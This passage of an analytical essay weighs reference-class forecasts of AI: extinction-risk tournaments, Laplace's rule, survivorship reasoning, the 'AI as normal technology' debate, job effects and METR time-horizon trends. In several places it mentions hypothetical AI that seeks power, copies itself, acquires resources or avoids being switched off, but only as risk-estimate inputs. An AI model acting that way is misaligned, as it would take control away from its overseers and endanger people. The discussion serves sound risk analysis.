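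Nearly all of these reasons are inside views. The superforecasters also don't seem to have simply applied a base rate for technologies. They put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074 percent, about a fifth of their figure for AI, although neither technology has ever caused human extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that they rated AI highest because it could deliberately search for survivors.

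Both medians may be unreliable. One reader of the results pointed out that 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about AI. The reader also noted that the general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers worded the question differently. Superforecasters are more practised with small probabilities, but few people can check whether 0.38 percent should have been 0.04 percent.

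### The adversarial collaboration

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Some observers blamed a lack of serious engagement, and several participants complained that their teammates had made little effort. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

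For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

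The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the growing political response to AI risk. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared.

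The dispute was partly about reference classes. One worried participant argued that because different classes imply different starting probabilities, people should doubt any that is extremely high or low. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the disappearance of large mammals from most continents after people arrived.

Over longer periods the two groups nearly agreed. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all intellectual work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450,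 compared with 2045 for the worried group. Most of the sceptics evidently accepted that a technology could end in disaster, but expected AI to take much longer to become so powerful.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had answers by then. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The next table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* to show how likely each group had thought the actual results were.

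| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. That isn't enough to conclude that the experts are probably right about extinction too, because the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. A general habit of expecting fast technological change would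 have helped on the AI questions and hurt on the hydrogen question, so the AI results alone can't show that the experts understood AI better.

The check also showed no meaningful correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Those who had forecast well so far gave estimates ranging from low to high.

Even a perfect forecaster of AI progress would have answered only part of the question about extinction. We can split the probability into two factors:

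P(extinction from AI) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(AI causes extinction, if it arrives)

Scores on mathematics problems bear mainly on the first factor. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the second question covered extinction from any cause. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that such AI was coming.

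Fast progress may also affect the second factor by leaving less time to make AI safe. One tournament team cited a forecasting contest in which people underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. One benchmark is very little evidence, but a larger set of such results would be more direct evidence about the risk of extinction than another gold medal for AI.

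Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. This gives some support to using base rates for forecasts over two or three years. But an algorithm that always predicts no extinction will be right every year unless extinction happens, and we can't use its score so far to tell whether the yearly risk is one in ten thousand or one in a million.

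### Laplace's rule and the choice of unit

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule that applies to events that have never happened. Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and that before the first trial we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n trials without the event, its chance in the next trial is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

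where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Suppose there have been ten general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, and AI is the next. The rule gives it a 1 in 12 chance of causing extinction, or about 8 percent. If we count a thousand inventions instead, the chance is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 percent. Both figures describe the same history.

We can also run the rule backwards to find how many harmless technologies would produce each forecast. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent corresponds to about 261, and the experts' 3 percent to about 31. Neither group worked this way, but a difference in how many technologies they counted could by itself produce a gap this large.

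Estimates go wrong partly because people change units midway through the calculation. If the ten general-purpose technologies contained a hundred inventions each, AI presumably contains about a hundred as well. After n trials without an extinction, the chance that at least one of the next m trials causes extinction is m/(n + m + 1). With 1,000 past inventions and a hundred more from AI, that is 100/1,101, or 9 percent. Someone who gets 0.1 percent has counted each past technology as a hundred inventions but AI as only one.

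| Unit | Past trials | Future trials | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 10 | 1 | 8% |
| Inventions, with AI as one | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Inventions, with AI as a hundred | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Years since the first atomic bomb, to 2100 | 81 | 74 | 47% |
| Years of human existence, to 2100 | about 300,000 | 74 | 0.02% |

The last two rows cover extinction from any cause. The superforecasters put the probability of that by 2100 at 1 percent, so counting the years since 1945 gives an estimate 47 times as high as theirs.

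The high numbers come from Laplace's starting assumption that an event has a 50 percent chance before any cases have been observed. A forecaster could reasonably start at 1 percent instead. With a similar rule, 1/(n + 100), ten harmless technologies would lower the estimate only to 0.9 percent. The forecast would depend almost entirely on the starting estimate, which we can't get from the record of technologies.

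### What survivors can observe

Anyone who counts past human extinctions will count zero, because an extinction would have left nobody to do the counting. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation affect what the observer can find.

Suppose we think humanity is equally likely to live in a safe world, where each major technology has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, or a dangerous one, where each has a 10 percent chance. The chance of surviving ten technologies is 99 percent in the safe world and 35 percent in the dangerous one. But anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whichever world they live in. On this reasoning, the record is not evidence about which world is ours, and the probability of the safe world stays at 50 percent. It would rise to 74 percent if we updated on the survival chances alone.

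Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people are more likely to exist in the safe world, so anyone who treats their own existence as evidence gets 74 percent again. Philosophers still disagree about when we may treat our existence as evidence.

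Either way, the selection effect at most removes one reason for thinking the risk is low, and doesn't show that it is high. It also has little effect on evidence about smaller disasters. If a technology had killed a tenth of humanity within five years, most people would have survived to record it, and there is no such case. The absence of such disasters is a better reason for optimism than the absence of extinctions, though it bears more directly on the tournament's question about catastrophe than on extinction. Survivors can also study near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which make the record look less reassuring.

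### Why predictions of doom failed

Selection affects the second reference class in the same way. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who calculates the failure rate of such predictions will get 100 percent.

A fairer class would include warnings about disasters that leave survivors, and some of those came true. Epidemiologists, for example, had warned of a pandemic for years before COVID-19. The class would also include false alarms, but these were wrong for different reasons. Von Foerster's population curve went wrong because families began having fewer children. Y2K is harder to classify. Little broke on 1 January 2000, but companies and governments had spent years repairing their software, and a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. But countries that had repaired much less also had few failures, so at least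 some of the warnings were exaggerated. To the extent that repairs did prevent failures, Y2K is reassuring about AI only if people are doing similar work to prevent a disaster now.

The record of failed predictions counts most against people who are nearly certain of doom by a given date, and much less against a forecast of 3 percent. If 20 independent warnings each correctly give disaster a 3 percent chance, there is still a 54 percent chance that none of the disasters happens. A list of "failed" predictions is therefore hard to use unless it includes how confident each forecaster was.

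### The burden of proof

The best defence of a low base rate doesn't depend on an exact count. One reader of the collaboration's results argued that the worried side predicts a break with all of history, so it has to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that such an argument is probably too weak to be an exception if it fails to persuade people selected for their accuracy.

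In a well-known argument, Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI in several steps. He gave a 65 percent chance that it would become feasible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and a 65 percent chance that some of the dangerous ones would seek power and do enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all four, about 14 percent. His estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5 percent.

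Every extra step lowers the product of the probabilities, so sceptics distrust such chains. But the number of steps depends on how finely the writer divides the story, just as the number of trials depends on what counts as an invention. Four steps at 70 percent each give 24 percent. If a writer splits each step in two and carelessly keeps 70 percent for all eight, the same story gets 6 percent. The worried participants also argued that survival requires many things to go right, so they could write a similar chain for survival.

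Sceptics can add that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. Makrehchi mentions the deterrence and treaties that followed nuclear weapons. In this argument, people notice a danger, become frightened and make rules, so it offers a mechanism as well as a count of cases. The three worried participants who lowered their forecasts did so after seeing the first part of this process, as politicians responded to AI.

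What counts as control affects how reassuring the record of control is. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI. If they are right, people could control AI as well as they have controlled nuclear weapons and still face a serious risk.

The burden of proof also doesn't settle how likely extinction is. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it was the claim that people would go on surviving next to something more intelligent than themselves. A burden of proof determines who has to argue first. It is a good reason to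 give any one detailed story of extinction a low probability, but it doesn't determine whether all the stories together deserve 0.1 percent or 3 percent.

The main reply to the low base rate is that no past technology is comparable to AI. Most inventions could never have killed everyone, so the fact that they didn't is no evidence about one that might. Salmon's test would separate these inventions from the few that could kill people on a very large scale, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Unlike advanced AI, neither of those can make plans or look for survivors. This difference matters for extinction because the sceptics' best argument, that nobody would bother to hunt down the last remote villages, depends on what the attacker wants and can do.

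If this reply is right, the class of technologies supports no forecast, whether a sceptic's 0.1 percent or a worried researcher's 8 percent. Both have to argue about mechanisms, as the tournament teams mostly did, and a sceptic may still reach a very low number that way. The median sceptic in the collaboration would have raised their estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if evaluators concluded by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A steam engine can't do any of these things, so a forecaster who would raise an estimate tenfold on learning that AI can is no longer treating AI as just another invention.

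## Electricity and computers as a guide to how fast AI changes the economy

The record of past technologies may help us judge how fast AI will change the economy, though it is little help in judging whether AI could kill everyone. Steam, electricity and computers all changed economies, and historians have measured how long each took.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of and that will spread much as earlier tools did. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

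### From a new method to an economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor state more of their reasoning than most forecasters do. They distinguish between invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and organisations starting to use the products). In his World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits adoption in two and lists what slows each stage.

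| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

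Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so developers need people to use a product before they can improve it. He cites self-driving cars, which took decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the assumptions behind the slow timeline, asks in its subtitle what would happen if nobody could develop human-level AI "in an Ivory Tower". If developers can do it there, this obstacle is much weaker.

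An opponent can dispute any row of the table, which makes this a better argument than a bare comparison with electricity. But the rows don't include durations, and learning to use a new tool might take a month or ten years. The estimate of decades comes from the record of past general-purpose technologies. Narayanan repeated it in a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, and said that the historical analogy "gives us a lot". The forecast therefore still depends on grouping AI with those technologies, because it assumes that these obstacles will delay AI for about as long as they delayed electricity.

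### How factories adopted electricity

Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. David (1990) made this history famous among economists and joked that electric dynamos were then visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50 percent. By 1930 electricity provided 80 percent of factory power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

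A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built several storeys to keep the shafts short. In the 1900s and 1910s, many added electric motors but kept the old shafts and belts, so their factories worked much as before. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single storey, arrange the machines in the order that materials moved, and repair one section without stopping the rest.

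In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that productivity in American manufacturing began to grow markedly faster after the First World War, as this new type of factory spread. The new factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. Owners had delayed switching partly because it made no sense to scrap a steam plant that still worked. Electric factories therefore appeared first in fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment, where firms were building new plants anyway.

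Steam had also been slow to raise productivity. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830. Industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its overall productivity much.

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared industries county by county and found that electricity raised output per worker quickly and for a long time, "in contrast with established narratives". New equipment and organisational changes soon followed. This finding and the older account may both be right. If electricity reaches factories one after another, each factory can gain quickly while the country as a whole gains slowly.

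If American industry gained slowly from electricity because owners were slow to reorganise, firms using AI should expect a similar delay. If it gained slowly because most factories did not yet have electricity, the comparison suggests that AI will have a faster effect, since anyone with an internet connection can already use it.

### Which causes of the delay apply to AI

| Cause of delay | Factories | AI |
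|---|---|---|
| Access | Firms waited for power lines or bought generators | Nearly absent for anyone with a computer |
| Existing equipment | Owners kept steam plants that still worked | Usually weaker, though some old software lasts for decades |
| Reorganisation | Owners had to redesign buildings and layouts | Strong, because firms have to change how they divide and approve work |
| Expertise | Few people had designed an electric factory | Present, though AI can help to teach its users |
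| Law and safety | Few rules stood in the way | Often stronger, as in medicine |

AI most closely resembles electricity and computers in the need to reorganise work around it. ITWeb's *AI's productivity paradox* describes a manager who uses AI to prepare a four-hour report in two hours. If the same meetings and approvals follow, the firm may gain very little. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that institutions can resist change even when everyone sees the drawbacks of not changing. Air traffic controllers, for instance, still work with mid-twentieth-century technology.

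Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is easier to get access to than earlier technologies were. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s first had to save up for a computer, whereas a new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people at once. They think this has probably made AI spread only "slightly faster", because people still have to change their habits. That assumes lack of access caused only a small part of the earlier delay, which Fiszbein and colleagues question.

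Even if the causes matched perfectly, the class has too few members for us to predict how many decades AI will take. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, 61 years before Crafts's date. Factories were getting half their power from electricity about 38 years after the first generating stations opened. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, and computers produced a visible productivity boom about 24 years later. Each delay is a little over 60 percent of the one before, so if the pattern continued, the next would be about 15 years. But if we start the computer age in 1945 with ENIAC, an early electronic computer, the third delay becomes 50 years and the trend disappears. The formula for widening a forecast, applied to 61, 38 and 24, gives 41 ± 93 years. The class gives us a reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy within two or three years, but we can't use it to choose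 between fifteen years and forty.

Comparing AI to electricity also doesn't settle how long the productivity gains will last. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls electrification a good example but wants to give other episodes equal weight. These include the productivity boom that computers produced, which faded after about ten years, and the boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo led to further inventions and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries, so their effects on growth lasted longer.

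### Does slow change make AI normal?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow institutions, and says they are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it, because slow adoption is evidence about the organisations adopting a technology and much weaker evidence about the technology itself. On its account, every earlier technology helped people to think or to act on their thoughts, while AI does some of the thinking.

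Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with personal computers. The response also disputes this class on timing, arguing that AI is more like social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years to spread. This objection is weaker than the first because most of those products spread quickly among consumers, who could start using them without redesigning a business. That makes them a good class for forecasting how many people will try a chatbot, but not when an insurance company will reorganise around it.

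Narayanan and Kapoor had answered some of this in their companion essay of September 2025. They write that they are "just saying we should treat AI like we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies", and deny that they sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones and put AI in the first group. Their core claim is that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. They consider this a very weak claim, which many readers find almost tautological.

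The claim that the chain has many links is hard to deny because it fits a delay of three years as well as one of fifty, so it can't support a forecast of decades. And treating AI like other general-purpose technologies does put it in a reference class, whatever we call the class. Narayanan and Kapoor's denial is more convincing as a reply to readers who thought that "normal" meant boring or that progress was about to stop. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast, so whether a new model is disappointing or impressive shouldn't change whether people agree with them.

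That makes the forecast hard to refute with benchmark scores, but it can be tested in other ways, such as by considering recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scott Alexander treats it as central to the dispute, while Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their first essay. They answer that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or a hospital's habits. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. No earlier general-purpose technology could do research on its own successor, so we can't use past delays to judge how much this ability would matter.

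Part of the disagreement is about the word "normal". The EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* takes Narayanan to expect a gradual path to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong name for that outcome. Mounk made a similar point to Narayanan in the interview, saying that something on the scale of electricity still felt rather abnormal. Forecasters don't have to settle this, because the speed of a change and its eventual size are separate outcomes, and a reference class may be a good guide to only one of them.

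### Two classes and two forecasts

In a 2025 essay, the superforecaster Malcolm Murray named two rival reference classes for AI and made separate forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how fast the economy will grow. He gave a 60 percent chance that AI would match the best humans at digital work by 2030, and a 90 percent chance that the American economy would not grow by 19 percent in any year by then.

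These forecasts are consistent with each other. Murray gives a 60 percent chance that AI will match the best humans and a 10 percent chance of 19 percent growth by 2030. If that growth requires such AI, the chance of it happening once AI is that capable is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 percent. If the growth could also happen without such AI, the figure would be lower. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Murray therefore thinks that brilliant AI will probably coexist with a fairly ordinary economy for at least a few years, though he is more confident than they are that AI will become so capable.

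The threshold makes the second forecast easier to get right than it sounds. American growth last came near 19 percent in 1942, when the country was mobilising for war. If the economy grew by 8 percent every year, it would double in nine years and astonish most economists, but Murray's forecast would still be correct. Testing the slow view requires lower thresholds as well.

### What the adoption data measure

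Both sides claim the data support them, partly because they count different things. The next table separates AI use from measured results. The figures for firms come from ITWeb's description of a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The share of workers comes from Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*.

| What researchers counted | Result | Reported by |
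|---|---|---|
| American adults using generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | Narayanan |
| American workers using it at work | 41% | Mint |
| Businesses actively using AI | 69% | ITWeb |
| Respondents to a McKinsey survey who credit AI with any effect on their firm's operating profit | 39% | ITWeb |
| Executives who saw no effect on labour productivity in three years | 89% | ITWeb |

Consumer adoption figures are the least informative, despite being the most striking. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the slower growth of Facebook, Netflix and others. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network is of little use until your friends join, and that Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They also point out that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million users.

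User counts also don't show how little many people use AI. The 40 percent of American adults in the table used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, assuming that AI saves about a quarter of the time spent using it. Only the lower figure is small, though Narayanan presents both that way. The upper one is nearly half of a normal year's productivity growth, from a product on the market for less than two years.

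The share of work hours also allows a rough comparison with electricity. In 1899, eighteen years after the first generating stations opened, electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factory power. Generative AI reached a similar share of work hours in under two years, if the high estimate is right. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because a chatbot doesn't necessarily do all the work in the hours people spend using it. Still, the comparison shows that AI can be at an early stage of adoption and spreading much faster than electricity did.

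Some obstacles to using AI have disappeared very quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day. When GPT-5, released in August 2025, began choosing the type of model automatically, use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably see this as evidence that products matter more than raw capability. But the episode also counts against expecting delays as long as electricity's, because a single update removed this obstacle, and no single update could have rearranged every factory in America.

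Far more firms use AI than have seen results from it. Few of the executives had noticed any effect on productivity, though on average they expected AI to raise it by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The gains on individual tasks look much larger. When a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, they resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average.

National figures don't yet show much effect from AI either. The American economy grew by 2.2 percent in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, so each worker seemed to be producing more. But according to Mint, gaps that large between output growth and job growth have appeared in nearly a third of years since 1950. Spending on data centres raised output without making existing workers more productive, and tighter immigration removed many workers from less productive industries. One estimate put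 productivity growth at about 1.9 percent, slightly below its long-run average.

Forecasters who expect a transformation in ten years and those who expect it in thirty would both have predicted most of these results, because both expect heavy use and little measured effect in the first three years. The executives were also describing years when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. The data count against forecasts of a visible economic transformation by 2026, but hardly help to choose among other forecasts. Firms that have reorganised around AI would provide better evidence. If their output rises within a year or two, as output seems to have done in newly electrified industries, the delay may be much shorter than David's account suggests.

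### The same class applied to jobs

People often use the same group of technologies to forecast employment, arguing that AI will create more jobs than it destroys because past automation did. Tractors and looms eliminated an enormous amount of work, and far more people have jobs today than before those machines existed. But the forecast depends on AI resembling those machines in whatever produced the new jobs, which is a different property from the one that delayed electricity's effect on the economy.

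Economists usually explain the new jobs in terms of tasks. A machine takes over some tasks, goods become cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and producing those things creates tasks for workers. But this works only if people can do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. According to the EA Forum post, people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but it is unclear what they will do when machines replace brain power too.

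Horses are the usual counterexample. In the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for them, because railways brought more goods to stations and horses hauled those goods the rest of the way. A forecaster in 1900 could have pointed to decades in which the use of machines and the demand for horses had both grown. The United States then had over 20 million horses and mules. By 1960 it had about 3 million, because engines could do nearly all the work that farmers and hauliers had used horses for.

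People differ from horses in ways that affect the outcome. They can learn thousands of tasks, and they vote, so they can change the rules if things go badly. They also own the machines and buy what the machines produce. But ownership protects incomes better than it protects jobs, and many people own very little. The example of the horses shows that a long record of rising demand can end once a machine can do the whole range of useful tasks, though it doesn't show that people will lose their jobs.

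Some demand for human labour may survive even then, because people sometimes want a human to do the work. Theatres, for example, still employ actors despite competition from film and television. The economist Alex Imas suggests that people will spend more on goods and services whose value depends on who provides them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* tentatively argues that this probably won't be enough, because people now spend at least twenty times as much on film and television as on theatre.

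Salmon's test therefore gives different results for the two forecasts. For the speed of adoption, the important property is that organisations have to change before they benefit, which is true of AI as it was of steam and electricity. For employment, the important property is whether people remain better than machines at enough kinds of paid work. They did after every earlier wave of automation, so there is no record of what happens when they don't. A forecaster who expects AI to take decades because electricity did may be right, but still has no good reason to expect employment to recover as it did then.

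Electricity's effect on employment also varied. Fiszbein and colleagues found that output and employment both grew in places where an industry's firms were small to begin with, but where firms were large, productivity rose and employment didn't. A base rate for "electrification" combines these two results, even though the difference between them matters to workers.

### Radiologists and young workers

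Forecasts of rapid job losses also have a poor record. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now has 55 percent more radiologists than it did then. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to keep growing for decades.

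Narayanan also concedes that radiologists don't seem to have kept their jobs because of any identified ability in which they outperform AI, which weakens the standard explanation. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Legal responsibility, contact with patients and the growing demand for scans could all help to explain the hiring. This supports the view that human work will last, because it means that people can keep jobs even where machines match them. But radiology is only one profession, and a heavily regulated one, so it is weak evidence about others.

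Software is a harder test, since programmers adopted AI early and face few legal restrictions. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor added an essay called "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't" to *At a glance*, a list of their essays. The title describes what has happened so far and then makes a forecast, which depends on the assumption that engineers will always have something to do that AI systems can't.

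Both sides can cite the evidence on young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to their peers in less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs had held steady or grown. People who expect trouble see the decline as an early sign of it, because beginners often do the simple, well-specified tasks that AI can handle. Optimists stress that total employment has held up, as it did in earlier waves of automation.

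The relative decline of 13 percent compares one group with another, so it doesn't show that AI has eliminated 13 percent of these jobs. The difference between the groups may have other causes. One possible cause is a slump in hiring at technology companies that had expanded too quickly, though the decline remained when the economists left those companies out. The customer-support study also found that less experienced workers gained the most from the AI assistant. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, since they are now worth more, or fewer, since each one gets through more work.

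Past automation looks reassuring when judged by the total number of jobs, usually counted a generation later. But some workers lost a great deal, such as England's handloom weavers, whose wages collapsed as factories took over their trade. So even if AI belongs in the same class as past automation for total employment, that record offers little reassurance to a 23-year-old who can't find a first job. To forecast that person's prospects, we would have to spend several years following young workers in occupations exposed to AI and see whether they find comparable work elsewhere or stay behind their peers.

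## Measured tasks as a guide to what AI will do next

Employment data take years to collect, so many forecasters prefer to measure AI systems directly and extend the trend. The best-known measurement is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The leading models' horizon has grown from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026, and people often conclude that AI will soon do projects that take a person a month.

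This forecast relies on an unstated reference class, even though it doesn't mention any earlier technology. The curve comes from past models attempting test tasks, so it is evidence about future models doing real projects only if both belong in the same class.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours.

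To find these lengths, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

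chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, gives about 70 minutes as the length at which this model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Together the two figures imply a β of about 0.6.

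Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in about six years. The line through all the models gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, according to the same page. It also reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon is therefore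 a base rate for tasks grouped only by length, and Salmon's test would split the group if we could tell in advance which third a task belongs to.

### The groupings in the forecast

Written out, the argument for month-long projects runs:

1. The length of test task that the best models complete half the time has doubled every few months since 2019.
2. Future models, real work and month-long tasks resemble past models, test tasks and shorter tasks in whatever produced that record.
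3. So AI will soon complete month-long projects about half the time.

The second line groups older models with newer ones, test tasks with real work, and short tasks with long ones. Any one of these groupings could be wrong even if the other two are right.

METR's researchers are fairly open about the limits of their forecasts. Kwa and colleagues forecast that a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about mid-2029. They said most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real ones, neither of which their error bars covered. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's lines to a working year of 2,000 hours, but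 also cautions that the resulting dates depend on the trend continuing.

### Older models and newer ones

Suppose for now that test tasks are a fair sample of real work and that long tasks are like short ones. The date then depends on how fast the horizon grows. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8 doublings. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times based on Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged set of 228 tasks. They differ in how far back the fit goes. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach 167 hours at each doubling time.

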